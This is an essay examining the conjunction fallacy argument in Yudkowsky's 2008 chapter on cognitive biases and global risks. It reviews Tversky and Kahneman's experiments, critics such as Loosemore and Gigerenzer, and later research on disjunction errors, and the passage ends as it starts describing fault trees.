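# The conjunction fallacy in Yudkowsky's "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks"

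## The chapter and its argument about detailed scenarios

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in experiments published in 1982 and 1983. In 2008 the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to criticize the way people estimate the chance of human extinction, in his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He argues that detailed stories lead people to overestimate the chance of the scenario described and to underestimate the chance of an event that can happen in many ways. The argument is in section 5.5 and takes up less than four printed pages.

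The chapter is the fifth in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection on dangers as different as volcanic eruptions, pandemics and nuclear war. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, counted 25 authors and 22 chapters, and observed that separate research communities had until then mostly studied these dangers one at a time. The editors define global catastrophes loosely, by example. A disaster that killed ten million people would count, but one that killed ten thousand would not. Among these catastrophes they single out existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically.

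Bostrom and Cirkovic, the book's editors, put psychology near the front because some risks have to be estimated by judgment, and they thought every serious contributor to the field should be familiar with judgment's known faults. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters. Nobody has comparable data on, for example, the chance of a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next ten years, so analysts rely on "plausibility arguments, analogies, and subjective judgement".

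Yudkowsky was not a psychologist but a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also wrote the book's chapter on AI, and *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) advised anyone who meant to read both chapters to start with the one on biases. In the published chapter, he describes his aim modestly, as making readers curious enough to learn more. He also recommends that a committee examining a possible physics disaster include both physicists and someone who knows how people go wrong when they estimate risks, preferably one of the physicists. He admits that no experiments yet existed on the psychology of existential risk, so all of his evidence comes from studies of how people judge other things.

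### The terms

He drew on the heuristics and biases programme in cognitive psychology. Its researchers study reasoning errors that experiments can reliably reproduce, and they treat these errors as clues to how the mind works. A heuristic is a quick mental method that often gives a good rough answer, and a bias is the systematic error it produces. Most people, for instance, wrongly think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words that begin with R are easier to recall.

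A late dinner guest will do to explain the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a friend comes to dinner on a hundred snowy evenings and arrives late on thirty of them, and that on twenty of the thirty the snow had held up her bus. "She was late and the snow held up her bus" is a conjunction, the event that several things all happen. It cannot have happened more often than plain lateness, since every evening of the one sort is also an evening of the other. Mathematicians call this the conjunction rule:

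P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A disjunction is the event that at least one of several things happens. If a meeting at work had also delayed the friend on ten of those thirty evenings, then "snow or a meeting" delayed her on between twenty and thirty, depending on how often both happened on the same evening. Adding an event with "and" never raises a probability, and adding one with "or" never lowers it.

The host, looking out at the snow, may well find "She'll be late because her bus is stuck" more convincing than "she'll be late", because a stuck bus fits the picture of a snowy evening. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches a description or stereotype. Someone commits the conjunction fallacy when this heuristic leads them to rank a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Yudkowsky stresses that people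 don't decide to judge this way. They are unaware that they have judged how well the story fits instead of how probable it is, and notice only that the fuller story "seems more likely".

### Four steps

Yudkowsky does not number the steps of his argument, but section 5.5 contains four.

1. Added detail can raise the probability that people assign to a story, even though by the conjunction rule it can never make the story more probable.
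2. Money and effort then go to narrow, vivid threats. People might pay more, he suggests, for diplomacy to prevent China from waging war with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source.
3. Detailed reassurances create false security. "You don't need to worry, because of A, B, C, D and E" sounds thorough, but if the failure of any one of the five could be fatal, each new clause is one more thing that can go wrong.
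4. People in general overrate conjunctions and underrate disjunctions, and human extinction in the next century is a disjunction. Any of the dangers in the book could cause it, or something that none of the authors foresaw.

Accepting all of these claims could make a reader more worried or less, depending on which mistake the reader had been making. Someone who had been giving stories credit for their detail will find any particular catastrophe scenario less believable, while someone who had not been counting all the ways a safety plan could fail or a species could end will find catastrophe in general more believable.

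The claim about money is the most tentative of the four (people "might" pay more). Yudkowsky also doesn't state that a defence against every attacker is worth more than a defence against China only if it works about as well against China, at a comparable price. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the conjunction rule. He favours even broader measures, such as settling space, that would make humanity harder to wipe out whatever the weapon.

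Yudkowsky's point about reassurance applies when every part of the reassurance must hold. In his example, a United Nations commission must be first to develop nanotechnology and must keep it from spreading until somebody has built a shield, the shield must stop every accidental and malicious outbreak, and all this must last indefinitely. A list of five separate safeguards, any one of which would be enough, looks much the same, but each added safeguard makes people safer. One has to find out which kind of list a long reassurance is before objecting to it.

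### Kurzweil and the drafts of 2006

Readers first saw the section on 3 May 2006, when Yudkowsky posted a draft of it to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence would begin to transform the world. He was replying to Bob Seidensticker, who had asked what to do about irresponsible predictions that the public believes, and what Yudkowsky thought of Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, the book predicts human-level AI in 2029, mainly by extrapolating progress in computer hardware.

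In *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, Yudkowsky (2006) first granted that Kurzweil had argued for his main points in detail and deserved a detailed reply. He then pasted in the draft and applied it to Kurzweil's book. He pointed out that AI built by any method must be more probable than AI built by copying the workings of the human brain. Likewise, smarter-than-human intelligence is more likely to appear in some way than to appear because people merge with their machines, adding artificial neurons until the biological brain is a small fraction of the whole. His largest criticism was that the book contained "far, far too many details to be true".

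He then took back much of this criticism in parentheses. He admitted that to make it hold, he ought to pick a specific detail and argue at length that it was wrong, because otherwise one could make the same complaint about a detailed physics textbook.

The admission is correct, and a little arithmetic shows how much it concedes. The probability of a conjunction is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

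where the last factor is the probability of B supposing that A is true. The conjunction rule guarantees only that this factor is no greater than 1. A detail that is nearly certain given everything else costs the story almost nothing. Take a book of a thousand independent claims. If each has a probability of 0.99999, the chance that all of them are true is about 99%; if each has a probability of 0.99, it is about 0.004%. So the number of details condemns nothing by itself. The critic has to show that particular details are weak, and for that the critic needs to know about brains and computers. The psychology of judgment won't help.

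Yudkowsky believed that the two details he had picked out were weak, but he told readers they had no reason to take his word for it. Ten years later he offered some reasons in an interview quoted in the blog post *yudkowsky disagreement with kurzweil* (2016). He did not expect the first strong AI to be based on neuroscience any more than the first aeroplanes looked like birds. He compared merging people with machines to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, which engineers could not even begin to do until a century after the first cars, and a car would still be faster. These analogies are at least about the technology, but they fall well short of the lengthy argument he had called for.

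Yudkowsky also applied the rule to his own claim. In the same post, he guessed that Kurzweil had committed the conjunction fallacy because he did not know the research on biases. He then removed this explanation from his thesis, since Kurzweil was more likely to have committed the fallacy than to have committed it for that particular reason. Yudkowsky noted that his claim would now sound less plausible without a cause.

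The printed chapter turns the concession about Kurzweil into general advice. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error should first demolish the opponent's factual errors, and that if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. He thinks the conjunction fallacy is harder to abuse than psychoanalysis, because an accuser naturally goes on to list the details that seem "burdensome", meaning those that make a story more appealing but less probable, and others can then dispute the list.

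Yudkowsky had revised the section by the end of that summer. The draft of 31 August, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), restores an experiment in which students bet on rolls of a die. In May he had shown it to the mailing list only as material deleted from an earlier draft. In August he used it to answer the suspicion that people had simply misread the best-known question in this research, about a woman called Linda. Loosemore (2006) had raised the same suspicion in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, about two hours after the May post. It is impossible to tell whether Loosemore prompted the revision, since the section does not mention him and psychologists had been arguing over the point for years.

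The other change matters more to the argument. The May post already warns about reassurances, on the grounds that a plan that needs five things to go right will fail if at least one of them goes wrong. By August, Yudkowsky had widened this into a general claim that people tend to overrate conjunctions and underrate disjunctions, and had described extinction as a disjunction. Neither point is in the May post. The printed section follows the August text almost word for word. It does not restore a good line from the deleted material, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's remark that a narrative should be considered no more probable than its weakest link.

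### The forecast for 2005 to 2025

In the chapter's conclusion, Yudkowsky admits that he once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and says that this now seems to him "complete gibberish". He made a similar forecast in *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002), giving 2005 to 2020 as his range for the Singularity and 2008 to 2015 as the more likely part of it. His correspondent recalled that the range had been 2008 to 2025 a year earlier, and Yudkowsky gave no reason for the change in his message.

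Yudkowsky later made a similar complaint about himself, asking why he ever thought he could produce a tight probability distribution over a problem like that, and where he even got the numbers. Elsewhere in the chapter, he is suspicious of all probabilities except those that come strictly from actuarial data or a precise, well-confirmed model, and he had neither for his own estimate. The objection holds regardless of what happened by 2025, because an unsupported estimate can still turn out to be correct.

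Yudkowsky presents his forecast that AI would arrive between two given dates as one of the "overly detailed scenarios" he used to make up, in which every added detail was an extra burden. The conjunction rule does apply, since AI cannot be more likely to arrive between those dates than to arrive at all, but the plainer fault is overconfidence, which Yudkowsky discusses under a separate heading. Someone could avoid the conjunction fallacy and still give too narrow a range. In one study he describes under that heading, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and the answer fell outside the range 426 times in 1,000.

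The psychology changed Yudkowsky's mind, and he had found it by luck. He told the mailing list that he became aware of the field only in 2003 and had to throw out all of his earlier futurism and start over. The August draft, unlike the printed book, describes how he discovered it. He had read a casual description online of an experiment on overconfidence, with no references, and found it so hard to believe that he wrote to ask whether the result was real. The reply directed him to *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the collection of papers that helped to establish the field. He wrote that somebody should have warned him, rather than leaving him to stumble across it.

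## How added detail makes a scenario seem more likely

Most of the evidence that detail makes a story seem more likely comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which reported tests of more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. Yudkowsky describes three of their experiments and one by other researchers about travel insurance.

In the best-known experiment, 88 undergraduates read a description of Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Five were filler, and the other three were that she is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is both. Of the students, 89% ranked "both" above "bank teller", even though every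 feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a group of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, 85% did the same. When other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, their average ranking almost exactly matched the ranking by probability (correlation 0.98).

The second experiment uses a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenter rolls it 20 times, and a student wins $25 if a sequence chosen beforehand turns up on successive rolls. The choices are RGRRR, GRGRRR and GRRRRR. Green has a probability of 2/3 on each roll and red 1/3, so at any given position in the series

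P(RGRRR) = 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/243

P(GRGRRR) = 2/3 × 2/243 = 4/729

RGRRR has a probability of 2/243, or 6/729, which is 1.5 times the 4/729 probability of GRGRRR. The shorter sequence is the better bet even without the arithmetic, because GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green roll in front, so anyone who wins on the longer sequence would also have won on the shorter. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose GRGRRR. It contains a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like the result of rolling a mostly green die.

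The experiment closest to Yudkowsky's subject took place at the Second International Congress on Forecasting, in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect ordinary averages.) The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

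No analyst in Istanbul compared the two statements, which limits what the result can prove. An analyst who answered 0.47% contradicted only the other group's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman use "conjunction fallacy" only when people compare the two statements directly, and call the same pattern a "conjunction error" when separate groups judge them. Yudkowsky uses "conjunction fallacy" for both. The argument for using separate groups is that they are closer to ordinary life, where a doctor, a judge or a political analyst usually thinks about one event and has no reason to check the estimate against one for a broader event.

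### A detail that fits and a detail that explains

Linda's feminism raises people's estimates because it fits her description. When Tversky and Kahneman left the description out and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The invasion of Poland raises estimates by supplying something that would cause the superpowers to break off relations, rather than by matching a stereotype.

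Tversky and Kahneman used a question about heart attacks to test whether an added detail misleads more people when it suggests a cause. Mr F. is picked at random from a health survey of men of all ages in British Columbia. Is it more probable that he has had a heart attack, or that he has had a heart attack and is over 55? Of 115 students, 58% wrongly chose the second answer. Another 90 students saw a version in which the longer statement was that Mr F. has had a heart attack and Mr G., an unrelated man, is over 55. Mr G. is as likely to be over 55 as Mr F., but his age has no bearing on Mr F.'s heart, and the error rate fell to 29%.

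So about half of the errors depended on the link between age and heart attacks. One possible explanation for the other half is that people roughly average the probabilities of the two parts, which would put the conjunction between them. But averaging cannot explain all such errors. In a question about a student runner, 48% of respondents ranked the combination of a fast second half-mile and a mile in under four minutes as more likely than either on its own.

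Tversky and Kahneman attribute the causal effect to people finding it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An analyst may think a diplomatic break would be quite likely if Soviet troops entered Poland, and then not lower this estimate enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is. The heart-attack figures fit this account. In a version that asked for percentages, the people who broke the rule estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. The easier question seems to have raised the first group's estimates without replacing the question they were asked.

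Most catastrophe scenarios resemble the invasion of Poland example in that they add an accident, a motive or a chain of events to explain how the disaster happens. The forecasting and heart-attack results therefore apply to them more directly than the Linda result does.

### Whether the fallacy is real

Yudkowsky writes that the conjunction fallacy "has survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it". Tversky and Kahneman had tried hard to eliminate it by changing how they asked the question, and several of their changes greatly reduced it.

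| Problem | Version | People | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Linda | "Bank teller" becomes "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Linda | Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Linda | Rate each statement; graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
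| Heart attacks | Estimate percentages of the men surveyed | 147 | 65% |
| Heart attacks | The same, but first estimate the percentage over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Heart attacks | Estimate how many of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Heart attacks | How many of 100 men, after first estimating how many are over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Yudkowsky's sentence is true in that none of these versions eliminated the errors, but a reader would hardly guess from it that asking about 100 men, and about their ages first, cuts the error rate from 65% to 11%. People who picture a group of men can see that the older heart patients are only some of the heart patients. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the rates do not show how often people make them elsewhere. Later work supports the warning. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, call the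 fallacy reliable and systematic, but note that it is very rare for some events and reaches 80% or more for others.

The decline occurred only when the same people judged both statements. When separate groups each judged one statement, statistical training made no difference, and the professional analysts in Istanbul also committed the fallacy.

Other critics accept that people give these answers but deny that the answers are mistakes. Hertwig and Gigerenzer, in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people asked about Linda make intelligent guesses about what the experimenter means. "Probable" has everyday senses that are not mathematical, such as "plausible", and it may well be more plausible that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. On this view, the psychologists are wrong to hold people to the conjunction rule without regard to what the question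 is about. A related suggestion is that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when it appears next to "bank teller and feminist".

Neither suggestion explains the die problem, which never mentions probability and has no "and" to misread. Tversky and Kahneman also addressed the "not a feminist" reading in a study of 103 hospital doctors. The doctors ranked possible symptoms of a patient with, for example, blood clots in the lung. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a typical symptom and a rare one above the rare one alone. The instructions said that the patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question confirmed that they had understood this. When the experimenters showed 24 other doctors their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. Their reaction matters because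 Tversky and Kahneman count a judgment as a fallacy only if most people who make it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, had already answered Gigerenzer's earlier criticisms. They said that he had misrepresented their theory and ignored critical evidence, and that people make large, systematic errors about frequencies as well as probabilities. One of their examples from 1983 does not depend on how people interpret "probable". People who were asked how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing" gave a median estimate of 13.4. Others were asked how many would have N as their sixth letter and gave a median of 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has N as its sixth letter.

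Yudkowsky refers readers to a 2002 paper by Ashley Sides and colleagues for a summary of the evidence. They had people bet on clearly worded statements and found the fallacy as common as when they asked about probability. Although betting had reduced errors in the Linda problem, this result counts against the idea that money corrects the error. Letting people consult one another is more promising, since it sharply reduced errors when the economists Charness, Karni and Levin gave people the Linda problem with money at stake.

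Hertwig and Kahneman, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, later wrote *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001) with Barbara Mellers. The paper describes considerable controversy over whether people really violate the conjunction rule and whether representativeness explains their answers. Misreading probably explains some of the answers about Linda, but it does not explain the results with the die or the doctors, which are enough to establish that people commit the fallacy.

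### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore's reply to the May 2006 draft began with the linguistic objection, but he saw that it could not explain results from separate groups, since people cannot read between the lines of a statement they have never seen. He had a better argument about those results. The draft described one such result, from a question that Tversky and Kahneman put to 245 students in April 1982. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

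Loosemore suggested that the students who read only about a flood never thought of earthquakes. In his account, they considered ordinary floods, could not recall any that had killed so many people, and gave a low estimate. The other students learned from the earthquake version of a possible cause that the first group had missed. He presented this explanation as a possibility that still needed testing.

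Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper offers more support than Yudkowsky mentioned for the idea that detail works by reminding people of things they had overlooked. It describes the earthquake as a "reminder" of how a flood could happen. In a question about a man under police investigation, people thought it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. They report that adding a motive tends to have this effect when the motive does not come to mind as soon as one hears of the crime. They also asked the forecasters about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, with and without a dramatic rise in prices. Mentioning the price rise increased the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%, a much smaller effect than for Poland. They guess that a fall in consumption makes people think of higher prices anyway, in which case mentioning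 the price rise would have reminded few of them of anything new.

The Linda problem provides a rough test of how much merely mentioning a detail can raise a statement's perceived likelihood. Three separate groups rated different statements on a nine-point scale of likelihood. "Bank teller" scored 3.3 and "bank teller and feminist" scored 4.5. "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", which is logically the same as "bank teller", scored 3.9. So mentioning feminism without asserting it produced half of the increase. However, feminism fits Linda's description, and Tversky and Kahneman report no equivalent test for Poland, such as a group judging the chance of a diplomatic break "whether or not the Soviet Union invades Poland".

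Yudkowsky answered in August 2006 that the linguistic hypothesis was very old, that experiments had refuted it many times, and that Loosemore should read the literature. Loosemore had also tried the die problem and picked GRGRRR, because he looked at the proportions of green and red and didn't notice that RGRRR was shorter. Yudkowsky replied that psychologists call this judging by representativeness. He was right about the die and largely right about the linguistic point, but he did not address the separate groups. Loosemore posted the whole objection again the next day, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006).

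A year later, in *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2007) treated the separate groups in Istanbul as a strength of the experiment, because analysts who never saw the invasion mentioned cannot have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". That is correct, but separating the groups also allows one to think of a cause that the other has missed.

A reader who commented on *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out that when people give the more detailed scenario a higher probability, the conjunction rule shows that something is wrong but not which of the two figures to change. Suppose the right estimates in 1982 were 0.6% for a diplomatic break and 0.4% for an invasion and a break. Then the analysts who read about Poland were nearly right, and the others were much too low. If the right estimates were 0.14% and 0.05%, the detail misled people just as Yudkowsky says. Both pairs of figures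 obey the conjunction rule, and the experiment does not show which pair is right. The fact that neither event happened in 1983 does not settle the question either, since both groups thought their scenario very unlikely.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* that the effect is seldom a fallacy when people can learn from the events they are judging, a position close to Loosemore's. But reminders cannot explain everything. In the heart-attack problem, all the students saw both statements, including the reminder about age. The reminder should have made the heart attack more believable in both, yet 58% still chose the longer one. Loosemore's own account also implies that students made a mistake about the detailed story. He supposes that those who read about the earthquake took its connection with the flood more or less for granted and gave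 the chance of a deadly earthquake, which is too high a figure for an earthquake that causes a deadly flood.

Both things probably happened in Istanbul, but nobody can tell from the averages how much each contributed. A reader who finds a detailed account of an escaped laboratory virus more convincing than the bare statement that a pandemic could kill a billion people is being inconsistent, and the right correction depends on whether they had already considered such an escape. If they had, they should discount how convincing the story feels, but if they had never thought of it, they may need to raise their estimate for pandemics in general.

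### From judgment to spending

The insurance study is the only one of the chapter's four experiments that measured what people would pay for protection. Yudkowsky reports that researchers asked separate groups of Wharton business students, who were due to travel to Bangkok for their course, what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. Students offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the entire trip. The policy for the entire trip covered everything the other two did, plus attacks in Bangkok, yet students offered less than half as much for it as for the flight home.

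Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, describe the choices in their experiments as hypothetical, but add that examples from real insurance markets suggest people make the same errors when they actually buy. It is less clear what participants got wrong, because the researchers found distorted perceptions of risk but also found that the presentation of premiums and benefits changed how people valued them. A student may offer more to insure a flight because a bomb on a plane is easier to picture, or more frightening, without thinking it more probable than an attack at any point on the trip. This would not be the conjunction fallacy, though it would still be a reason to expect people to spend more on vivid threats.

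Students' choices about travel insurance are also limited evidence of how governments set budgets. Yudkowsky's example of China and nanotechnology is not backed by an experiment of its own. For governments, he relies on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained both before and after Hurricane Katrina that the United States was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism scenarios with money taken from emergency services that could have responded to any disaster. If Schneier was right about the spending, a mistake about probability is only one possible cause. An official who expects to be blamed for an attack on an unguarded stadium has good reason to guard it, however unlikely the attack.

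Unlike the Wharton students, a government choosing between defences can also compare them. Someone can point out that a shield against every attacker also covers China. People make fewer errors when they see how one category contains the other, and the results of letting people consult each other also suggest that this would help. It might not help enough, since most of the students who bet real money on the die chose the worse sequence even though they could see both. The chapter cites no study in which people divide a real budget between a narrow defence and a broad one.

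## Why many routes to failure are underestimated

Yudkowsky's claim that people underrate an event with many possible causes comes from research on gambling, separate from the experiments on Linda and Poland. He illustrates it with two sets of seven events. People tend to overestimate the chance that seven events will all happen if each has a probability of 90%, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven will happen if each has a probability of 10%. He leaves out the correct answers. If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes any other more or less likely, the answers are

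P(all seven happen) = 0.9^7 ≈ 48%

P(at least one of seven happens) = 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

In the lower line, 0.9^7 is the chance that none of the 10% events happens, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

The chapter does not mention independence, but the correct probabilities depend on it. Suppose a machine needs seven parts, and each part works on 90 days out of 100. If the parts always break down on the same days, the machine works on 90 days. If no two of them ever break down on the same day, the breakdowns take up 70 days and the machine works on only 30. So the chance that seven 90% events all happen can be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and by the same reasoning the chance of at least one of seven 10% events can be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Someone who answers 80% for the machine may have forgotten to multiply, or may believe, perhaps correctly, that the parts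 tend to fail together. To show that people are mistaken, an experimenter needs plainly independent events, which are easy to set up with marbles.

### Betting on marbles

The marbles come from Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), in which people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman describe the bets in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973; Yudkowsky cites the version published in 1974). One bet was to draw a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Another was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, a 48% chance. The third was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, so both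 times they chose the bet they were less likely to win.

The two bets' chances of winning differ by only two percentage points, so we can infer the direction of people's error from their choices, but almost nothing about its size. Someone who estimated the chance of drawing seven reds at 51% would choose the same bet as someone who estimated it at 85%.

Other studies suggest that the error can be large. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, cites a finding by Paul Slovic that people were much less willing to bet on one event than on four events that all had to happen, even when the two bets had the same chance of winning (for example, one event at 41% and four at 80% each). Fischhoff showed people three spinners, each a dial with a black sector, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The correct answers ranged from 12.5% down to 0.2%.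 As a group, the respondents greatly overestimated. Fewer than half consistently followed the conjunction rule, under which the answer can be no higher than the probability for the least likely spinner, and even those who did tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. Fischhoff used spinners because a survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency had used pairs of them to represent people's personal risk from hazardous waste.

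Tversky and Kahneman explain the marble bets by anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. To demonstrate anchoring, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In the marble bets, people start from the chance of drawing red once and adjust too little, whether down from 90% or up from 10%.

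They then apply this to complex systems, such as a nuclear reactor or a human body, which malfunction if any essential component fails. People who anchor on the reliability of one component will underestimate the chance of a breakdown. If a system has 1,000 essential parts and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

But engineers know this too, and they install backups. One of Fischhoff's examples is a reactor accident in which a faulty valve goes unnoticed, an emergency calls for it, and the backup valve is out of service for maintenance. That accident is a conjunction, so people who overestimate conjunctions are likely to overestimate its probability. But a reactor has many possible accidents of this kind, any of which would be enough, and people underestimate the chance that at least one will happen. The two errors therefore push the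 estimate of total risk in opposite directions, and we can't tell from anchoring alone which will be larger.

### Averages and noise

Researchers still disagree about why people make these mistakes, and the disagreement matters here because the rival explanations have different implications for rare disasters.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether experience reduces this overestimation. They had 29 students in Basel watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes and then estimate the chance of drawing particular pairs. After 40 draws from each box, the students overestimated the chances by 18 percentage points on average. After 40 more, they still overestimated by 17, although they had become better at telling likelier pairs from less likely ones (the correlation with the correct answers rose from 0.41 to 0.62).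 In a further experiment, students who could see their own estimates for the single boxes while judging the pairs overestimated by 8 points, compared with 20 for students who worked from memory. An analyst who wants to avoid the error would do better to write down the probability of each component than to study more cases.

Nilsson and colleagues think that most people take a kind of average in which the less likely event counts for more. With the weights they used,

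estimate = 0.8 × lower probability + 0.2 × higher probability

Suppose someone estimates the chance that two independent events will both happen by averaging their probabilities, with four-fifths of the weight on the lower one. For events of 50% and 80%, this gives 56%, but the correct answer is 40%, found by multiplying. An average can't fall below the lower of the two probabilities, so people who estimate this way will overrate conjunctions even if they know the probability of each event exactly.

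Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose instead that people reason according to probability theory but have unreliable memories. Imagine a commuter who estimates how often the train is late by thinking back over past journeys, and who misremembers a fraction d of them, recalling some late trains as punctual and some punctual trains as late. If the true proportion of late trains is P, the commuter's estimate will on average be

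P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d

If d is 10%, an event with a true probability of 98% is estimated at 88%, one of 2% at 12%, and one of 50% at 50%. The errors do not cancel out for a rare event, because there are far more cases where it didn't happen that can be misremembered as cases where it did than the reverse.

If this is right, people underrate anything that is more likely than not and overrate anything that is less likely than not, whether or not it is a disjunction. If the real chance of at least one of several disasters were 5%, someone with a memory like the commuter's would put it at 14%, which is the opposite of the error Yudkowsky warns about.

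Costello and Watts support their account with a clever test. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

If noise is the only problem, the errors on the two sides of the equation should balance, and in the experiments people's estimates came very close to satisfying it. However, estimates made by averaging the probabilities of the two events can also satisfy the equation. If people give the more likely event as much extra weight in an "or" as they give the less likely event in an "and", the two averages always add up to P(A) + P(B).

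Other evidence counts against noise as the whole explanation. If noise caused conjunction errors, the people with the most erratic estimates should make the most errors, but Nilsson and colleagues found no such relationship. By the last round of the version with estimates on screen, six of the 20 students were breaking the conjunction rule more than 90% of the time, and their estimates were very stable from one round to the next (an average correlation of 0.92). Noise does not explain the marble bets either. It would pull 48% and 52% slightly towards 50% without changing their order, so a clear majority should not have chosen the worse bet. However, those gamblers were told what was in the bags, whereas Costello and Watts's account concerns probabilities that people estimate from memory. Anchoring and averaging explain more of these experiments, but a noisy memory may well matter more when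 people judge how common wars or epidemics are.

### From marbles to forecasts

The best evidence that people underrate disjunctions outside games of chance comes from Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*. They asked 174 students in Ohio to rank forecasts by probability. One problem concerned whether Syria and Israel would sign a peace treaty by the end of the year and whether Bill Cosby's television show would finish the season in the top ten. The students ranked each event and the statement that one or the other would happen. More than 80% of the time, they ranked the "or" statement below at least one of its parts. Changing "A or B" to "A or B, or both" made no difference, so the students had not just taken "or" to exclude both. Carlson and Yates also suspect that averaging causes the error. They acknowledge that earlier studies disagreed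 and that some found few errors of this kind.

Yudkowsky offers two examples of his own, and both are weaker. He suggests that the bias may help explain why only 44% of entrepreneurial ventures survive for four years, since a founder has to judge whether the funding, staff and customers will all materialise. (A footnote adds that the figure covers all new businesses, including small restaurants.) But a survival rate does not show what the founders expected. Someone who knew the odds might still open a restaurant because success would pay well or they had always wanted one. The example would need the founders' own estimates, which the chapter does not give.

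His other example is an observation by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Lawyers summing up a case prefer to argue that several things all happened, rather than that one of several things happened, although disjunctions are "much more probable than are conjunctions". That holds when the two have the same parts, but not in general. If two independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 19%, which is lower than the 48% chance that seven independent 90% events all happen. Even if Dawes is right about lawyers, his observation only shows what they expect to persuade a jury. Testing whether they are right would take an experiment on jurors.

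### A car that will not start

In all of these experiments, participants are told the possible events. Somebody estimating a real risk has to think of them, and may leave some out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, and theirs showed why a car might not start.

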